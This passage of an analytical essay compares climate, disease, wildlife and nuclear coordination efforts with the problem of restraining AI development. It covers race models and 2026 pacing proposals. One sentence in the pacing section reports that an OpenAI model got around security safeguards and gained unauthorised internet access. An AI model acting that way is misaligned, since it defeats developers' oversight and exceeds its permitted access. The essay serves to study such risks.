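A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. It could escape this penalty by leaving, as Canada did in 2011 when its emissions were far above its target. In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. The largest reductions, however, came from the economic collapse of the Soviet bloc before the treaty existed. World emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015,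 according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which adds up to about 50 per cent.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Nearly every country joined, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Other governments can check most emissions from fuel statistics and satellite data, but the agreement imposes few obligations that a country could violate and no penalty for leaving. The United States has left twice. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the second departure would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

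Most countries pay for their own emissions cuts. Rich countries have promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035, partly to help them adapt to a warmer climate. That is about 1,300 times the yearly size of the ozone fund. Donors have been slow to keep earlier promises.

Carbon Brief reports that emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. The table compares the cuts countries have pledged with the cuts they would need, using UNEP's summary as republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

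| | Change in world emissions, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|
| If countries carry out their latest pledges | −11 to −15% |
| To have a good chance of staying below 2°C | −24% |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it | −45% |

Even if countries fully delivered the pledges, the world would warm by 2.6°C this century, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

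What each country would have to give up is a bigger obstacle to cutting emissions than the number of countries involved, and it is also the larger difference from the Montreal Protocol. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and its members other than the African Union produce 76 per cent of emissions. Those 20 members could therefore make most of the cuts, and they are not many more than the 11 parties that the Montreal Protocol needed to take effect.

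That cost is falling. Emissions have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, and solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheaper energy has probably contributed more to this than the Paris Agreement, since countries would want it anyway. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and subsidies helped make solar panels cheap, but governments began paying those subsidies long before Paris.

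### Smallpox

Eradicating smallpox or polio requires eliminating the disease in every country. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was spreading in 31 countries and killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred ten years later.

According to WHO's official history, by Frank Fenner and colleagues (1988), the campaign cost about $300 million. The affected countries paid about two thirds and international donors the rest. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed eradication, gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. The campaign was a bargain for rich countries. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease from returning, so two years of that spending would have covered the entire campaign.

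Even so, the assembly that sets WHO's budget approved the first $2.4 million a year by only two votes, because many government delegates doubted that eradication was possible. WHO then had to ask repeatedly for donations, while countries that gave nothing could expect the same savings as those that gave.

No country gained from keeping smallpox, but some governments hid outbreaks to protect their trade and reputation. Iran did so in the early 1970s. The infection spread to Iraq, and in 1972 a pilgrim returning from Iraq brought it to Yugoslavia. There, 175 people fell ill and the government vaccinated about 18 million.

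Smallpox outbreaks were hard to hide for long because nearly everybody with the disease developed a distinctive rash. People generally did not infect others before falling ill. Health workers carried pictures of the rash from house to house and offered rewards for reports of new cases. When they found a patient, they vaccinated everyone nearby, so they did not have to vaccinate a whole population to stop the disease. A single dose was usually enough. WHO had no power to punish countries that held back, and sent them staff and vaccine instead.

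### Polio

Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly children, in more than 125 countries. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) reports 52 cases of wild polio in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan. That is a fall of more than 99.9 per cent, but the virus is still spreading 26 years after the deadline.

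| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Global campaign | 1967–1980 | 1988 to the present |
| Infections with unmistakable signs | Nearly all | About 1 in 200 |
| Vaccine doses for each person | Usually 1 | At least 3, often many more |
| Total cost | About $300 million | More than $20 billion |

Prices rose roughly fourfold between the two campaigns, so inflation explains only a small part of the difference in cost. The symptomless infections explain much more. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, a chain of 100 infections has about a 61 per cent chance of paralysing nobody. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, the virus may have reached several other towns. Health workers therefore have to vaccinate nearly every young child in the area repeatedly, whereas they could contain smallpox by vaccinating the people around each case. They can also detect hidden infections by testing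 sewage, but this doesn't show who is infected.

The oral polio vaccine has itself caused outbreaks. It is cheap, but it contains a live, weakened virus that can pass from child to child. Where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can keep spreading until it can cause paralysis again. Most of these outbreaks came from the type 2 strain, whose wild form had already disappeared. In April 2016, about 155 countries and territories therefore stopped using the type 2 oral vaccine within two weeks of each other.

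The countries coordinated the change to the polio vaccine remarkably well, but the advice they all followed underestimated the risk. The weakened virus was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little protection against it. An independent evaluation commissioned by the polio programme and released in 2024 called the change an unqualified failure. By its count, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children since the change.

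Conflict keeps polio vaccinators away from the places that need them most. Several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination in 2003 amid rumours that the vaccine was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries. In 2011 the American Central Intelligence Agency ran a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden. Militants there have since banned polio campaigns and murdered vaccinators. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have at times forbidden vaccinators to go from house to house.

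The two remaining countries also reinfect each other. Afghanistan had 42 cases by 23 October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 11 cases by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). Their combined total of at least 53 already exceeds the total for 2025. Both countries plan to vaccinate in the same week in December, and Pakistan aims to reach more than 45 million children.

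Donors are withdrawing from the polio campaign. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs it, announced in October 2025 that it would have to cut its 2026 budget by 40 per cent. Two months later, donors pledged $1.9 billion, most of it from the Gates Foundation and Rotary International, which left the partnership's plans up to 2029 about $440 million short. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding (Levin, *World Polio Day*, 2026). Health aid as a whole may fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026 (PMNCH, *Global Funding Crisis Deepens*, 2026).

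Falling case numbers make money for polio eradication harder to raise. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s (Herriman 2026, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*), so a family there could see what the vaccine was for. When there are only a handful of cases a year, parents and ministers may reasonably think that clean water or measles vaccines would save more children. WHO has warned that giving up on eradication could bring back as many as 200,000 cases a year within a decade, but most of them would be in poor countries, not in those that pay for the campaign.

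### Fur seals

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend the rest of the year at sea. In the late nineteenth century, crews from Canada and later Japan shot them in open water. Many of the dead seals sank before the hunters could reach them, and most were females, whose pups then starved on shore. Hunters on the islands could instead take young males, few of which would ever breed. The herd on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States had bought with Alaska, fell from perhaps two million or more to about 200,000.

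An agreement between the United States and Britain did not work. In 1893 an international tribunal ruled that the United States could not stop Canadian ships on the high seas, but it banned American and British subjects, including Canadians, from hunting within 60 miles of the Pribilofs. The ban did not apply to Japanese crews, who hunted inside the zone.

In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a convention that ended commercial hunting of fur seals at sea. The United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands, each agreed to give 15 per cent of their skins to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan promised 10 per cent of the skins from its small herd to each of the others. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance.

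The United States kept 70 per cent of its harvest, so it gained from the deal once the harvest was about 43 per cent larger than it would have been without it (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). Canada and Japan received skins without sending out ships. Each country could seize the others' ships if it caught them hunting. All four also banned imports of sealskins without an official mark. Because the ban covered London, the centre of the trade, a hunter from a fifth country would have had trouble selling his catch.

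The Pribilof herd grew to well over a million by the 1940s. The convention was only part of the reason, because the United States also stopped commercial killing on the islands for five years from 1912. Falling demand does not explain the growth well, since sealskin coats remained fashionable for decades. But the earlier slaughter had made the agreement easier to reach. The Canadian fleet had shrunk from more than fifty ships to a handful, so Canada was giving up an industry already in steep decline.

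Japan pulled out in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish. The four countries signed a new convention in 1957 with similar payments.

### Whales

Whaling should have been almost as easy to control. By the late 1950s, five countries did nearly all the factory-ship whaling in the Antarctic: Norway, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Netherlands. All five belonged to the International Whaling Commission, which governments had created in 1946 to conserve whales and keep the industry in business.

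The commission set one quota for all the fleets to share, initially equivalent to 16,000 blue whales a season. Any whale that one crew spared was available to the next, so companies built faster ships and the season shrank from about four months to two. The quota was also too high. In the 1962–63 season the limit was 15,000, but the fleets could find only about 11,300. Any member that disliked a decision could exempt itself by filing an objection within 90 days, so the commission rarely set limits that the whaling countries would not accept.

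Nobody could compensate the whalers the way the Americans compensated the seal hunters, because no country owned the whales. The industry had also put its money into ships with little other use. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that even a single owner might have hunted whales to extinction. If a whale population grows by 5 per cent a year and money in the bank earns 10 per cent, the owner profits most by killing all the whales and banking the proceeds.

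Each country inspected its own ships. Chayes and Chayes wrote in 1993 that members had complied fully with the quotas, but Russian scientists were revealing at the time that they had not. Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, including protected species. The worst of the cheating stopped only after members began exchanging observers in 1972. By then, the number of Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 to about 360, according to a 2004 estimate by Trevor Branch and colleagues.

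In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The vote passed because many countries with no whaling industry to give up had joined the commission. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to exclude Japanese boats from American fishing grounds. Japan continued to hunt under permits for scientific research and left the commission in 2019. Norway never withdrew its objection and still hunts whales.

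Catches had collapsed before the moratorium took effect. Whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s and fewer than 20,000 a year by the early 1980s. Whale oil had gone mainly into margarine and soap, for which vegetable oils were cheaper. This competition and the scarcity of whales had driven Britain, the Netherlands and Norway out of the Antarctic by 1968. The commission had also protected humpbacks and blue whales in the 1960s.

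The moratorium's main achievement has probably been to keep whalers from coming back. Whalers have taken fewer than 2,000 whales in most years since 1990. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have recovered from about 450 to about 25,000, and without a ban they might have become worth hunting again.

### Which conditions mattered

| Effort | Who had to act | Cost, and who paid | Was cheating visible? | What happened to outsiders | Result |
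|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | 11 countries to start, then all | $21 billion for the US; rich countries helped the rest | Mostly, from air samples | Lost trade with members | 99.5% of the substances phased out |
| **Climate** | 20 G20 members for three quarters of emissions | $325 billion for the US under Kyoto; countries mostly pay for themselves | Mostly | Nothing | 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, near the record |
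| **Smallpox** | 31 affected countries | $300 million; two thirds from affected countries | Yes, once searchers arrived | Received staff and vaccine | No natural cases since 1977 |
| **Polio** | Over 125 affected countries; 2 still have the wild virus | Over $20 billion, largely from donors | Only partly | Received staff and vaccine | At least 53 wild cases in 2026 |
| **Fur seals** | 4 countries | Hunting at sea; island owners paid in skins | Yes, at sea and in port | Lost the main markets | About 200,000 seals grew to over 1 million |
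| **Whales** | 5 Antarctic fleets | Lost catches, with no compensation | Hardly, before 1972 | Little, until American threats | Antarctic blue whales fell by over 99% before recovery began |

Total cost distinguishes the successes from the failures better than the number of participants does. Ozone was cheaper to protect than the climate, and smallpox was cheaper to eradicate than polio. By contrast, five whaling countries failed for decades, while 31 countries got rid of smallpox in ten years. But total cost explains little of the whaling failure, since the whalers would mostly have given up catches that were about to disappear anyway.

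In the three clear successes, nearly every country whose help was essential either gained from taking part or received compensation, and the others could tell whether it had done its share. Governments could measure CFCs in the air, see smallpox on people's faces and check the marks on sealskins. Penalties for outsiders helped with ozone and seals, but the smallpox campaign succeeded without them. Precise knowledge of the danger was not essential either. Players in the threshold experiments needed to know the threshold almost exactly, but according to the American figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile whatever the limit was.

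Six chosen cases cannot prove a rule. They are famous partly because their results were striking, and less famous efforts might show a different pattern. There are also about as many possible explanations as there are cases. An irrelevant feature assigned to each effort by coin toss would match success and failure perfectly one time in 64, and someone who checked ten such features would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The results are also a matter of judgement, since the polio effort counts as a failure only by the standard of eradication, and whaling did eventually decline.

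Polio fits the pattern badly. Every government says it wants the disease gone, donors have covered much of the cost for the poorest countries, and sewage tests now reveal much of the hidden infection. By those standards, the campaign should have finished years ago. But it still depends on people who weren't party to the 1988 resolution, including militants who control territory and parents who have to let vaccinators in.

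## Restraint by a few powerful actors

Holding back a dangerous technology may only require a few laboratories or governments to leave it alone, whereas eradicating polio requires millions of people to act. But each of those few may have to give up a great deal of money or power. This is a weakest-link problem, because one that goes ahead can undo the restraint of all the rest.

### When one optimist is enough

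Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. All twenty care only about the common good, and nineteen decide against doing so. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the whole planet cools. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group to act more often than it should when any one member can act for everybody, because the member most optimistic about the action decides whether it happens.

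Let V be the project's true value to the world. Each actor's estimate of V is off by a random amount, independent of the others' errors, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. An actor refuses with probability F(−V), so the probability that at least one of n actors goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ⁿ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the project for a good one.

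| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one wants to | Chance that more than half want to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97% | Under 0.01% |

A majority vote therefore removes nearly all of the danger, if the losers respect the result. Actors who cannot hold a vote can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. An actor's decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else has refused, and those refusals suggest that the actor is too optimistic. In an example where projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should require about 1. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, objects to treating the curse as a problem for every agent.

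The same errors can also prevent agreements. If a treaty is worth 1 to the world but needs all five of these actors to ratify it, at least one will wrongly reject it 58 per cent of the time. A group like this may go ahead with too many dangerous projects and sign too few treaties to stop them.

The table exaggerates the danger if actors read the same research and make the same mistakes. It also leaves out the benefits of defiance. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that deferring to others might have silenced Galileo, and that history does not clearly favour their advice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that admission. But a scientist can withdraw a wrong theory, whereas Australians could not get rid of the rabbits that one landowner released in 1859.

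### Racing with fewer precautions

Rivals who want to win have a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

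Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

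s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an e of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent and each team has an 8 per cent chance of winning safely. If all five took full precautions, each would have a 20 per cent chance of winning safely. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only about 3 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster would still be 58 per cent.

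The next table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins a race with many competitors.

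The percentages depend on invented values of µ and e, but the model suggests that inspectors should tell rivals about each other's precautions and not about each other's progress, since rivals may behave worse if they know both.

### Seven months without certain experiments

Biologists held back from some genetic experiments in 1974, soon after they had learned to move genes between species. In July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The group feared that altered gut bacteria might escape and infect people.

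In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that grew stricter with the risk. Apparently nobody had broken the pause. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw grants from scientists who ignored them. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared outbreaks did not occur.

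Few laboratories had the technique, and its inventors, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, signed the letter. Each laboratory paused some of its experiments for about seven months, and so did its rivals. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, since biologists must publish a discovery to get credit for it.

### Two attempts to control the bomb

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists not to publish experiments that might lead to an atomic bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway.

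In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, with inspectors everywhere and no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

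In 1946, international control of atomic weapons depended on essentially two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union. Even so, the Americans would have had to give up their monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviets would have had to open a closed country to inspectors and forgo a weapon their rival already knew how to build. Whichever side moved first would also have been vulnerable to the other if the plan broke down.

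The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required much less. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The rest promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections and received access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By the 2020s, nine states had them, and about 190 had joined the treaty.

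| | Who had to hold back | What each gave up | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA pause, 1974–75** | A small number of laboratories | About seven months of some experiments | Scientists publish their results | No known violations |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Mainly two states | A monopoly, or the chance to end it | Inspectors throughout both countries | Never took effect |
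| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | About 185 states without the bomb | An option that most did not want | Inspectors track nuclear material | Nine nuclear-armed states |

The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. The treaty has also survived defections. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but Japan and South Korea did not follow. Each state that goes without nuclear weapons makes the world somewhat safer, even if another builds them.

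### Whether AI developers have to race

Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Many of them long dismissed slowing AI as hopeless. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argued that people can coordinate through shared opinion and stigma, without a world government.

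Grace questioned whether developers are in an arms race. In one of her games, two developers each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes the other's 10. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. The table shows the average payoff to the developer choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
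| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

This is an assurance problem, since each side does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, that holds when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 90 per cent neither side should build, whatever the other does. The AI researchers Grace surveyed typically put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which would make it a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. But if extinction is ten times as bad as losing everything to a rival, the lower limit falls to about 8 per cent.

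Better evidence of danger could therefore turn a race into an assurance problem, but only if every leading developer believes the evidence. Otherwise, by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, the developer least worried about catastrophe will go ahead. Restraint is also easier in Grace's examples than in AI. A country that forbids cloning does not fear that a neighbour will soon use clones to overpower it, and a national regulator can stop a vaccine trial without asking anyone abroad.

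Another objection is that campaigns for caution mostly slow down the careful developers. Grace answered that safety research can also help a reckless rival. In one of her models, half of a developer's safety work carries over to its rival, and the best response to a rival that devotes everything to speed is to devote everything to safety.

### Pacing AI in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means choosing how fast AI advances rather than halting it. The tools could make restraint easier to verify, but signing the letter committed nobody to stop work. Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had worked out how to pace AI development.

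In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposed a pause but called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One such limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.

Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors. If each new model takes four months to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 12 per cent to the time between models, while a wait of 60 to 90 days adds at most 50 to 75 per cent. The effect would be smaller if the company could carry on with older models during the wait.

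Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In the race model, one team's caution hardly changes the overall danger if no other team follows. Amodei thinks caution can spread, because talented recruits prefer responsible employers and rivals then copy those employers. That would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, though his evidence is mainly his own experience of hiring.

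A law would spread the burden of restraint across competitors and remove the need for them to trust each other. It would also reduce their risk of antitrust suits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Whatever its merits, the suit makes voluntary restraint harder to organise, since lawyers may advise companies not to discuss it. But companies could use an agreement to slow down as cover for spending less and charging more, so the narrow antitrust waiver Amodei requested needs close limits.

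David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that powerful companies would use regulation to serve themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and smaller developers cannot. He is right about fixed costs. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year, but would bankrupt most start-ups. Having fewer competitors might make the race safer, but it would also enrich the companies that remain. Exempting small models would answer much of the objection, but safety advocates warn that some small models are dangerous too. If so, far more developers must hold back than the handful at the frontier.

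The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and officials have since given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. A draft of one, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, several times the usual gap between leading companies.

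Verification is harder than it was for the biologists, because a company can profit from a model that it never publishes or releases. According to Scientific American, earlier in 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and acknowledged that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Evaluators inside companies could help, as could AI systems that check compliance without revealing secrets. Governments might also monitor the specialised chips that developers need, but Hashim and colleagues describe a growing scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China through an intermediary.

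An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. To the Chinese government, this may look like the Baruch Plan, which required the country that was behind to promise not to catch up. Grace answered such worries by arguing that if only fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China can propose that both countries slow down.

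The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and in November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI must always remain under human control. A hotline makes it easier to warn a rival about an accident, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other has slowed down.
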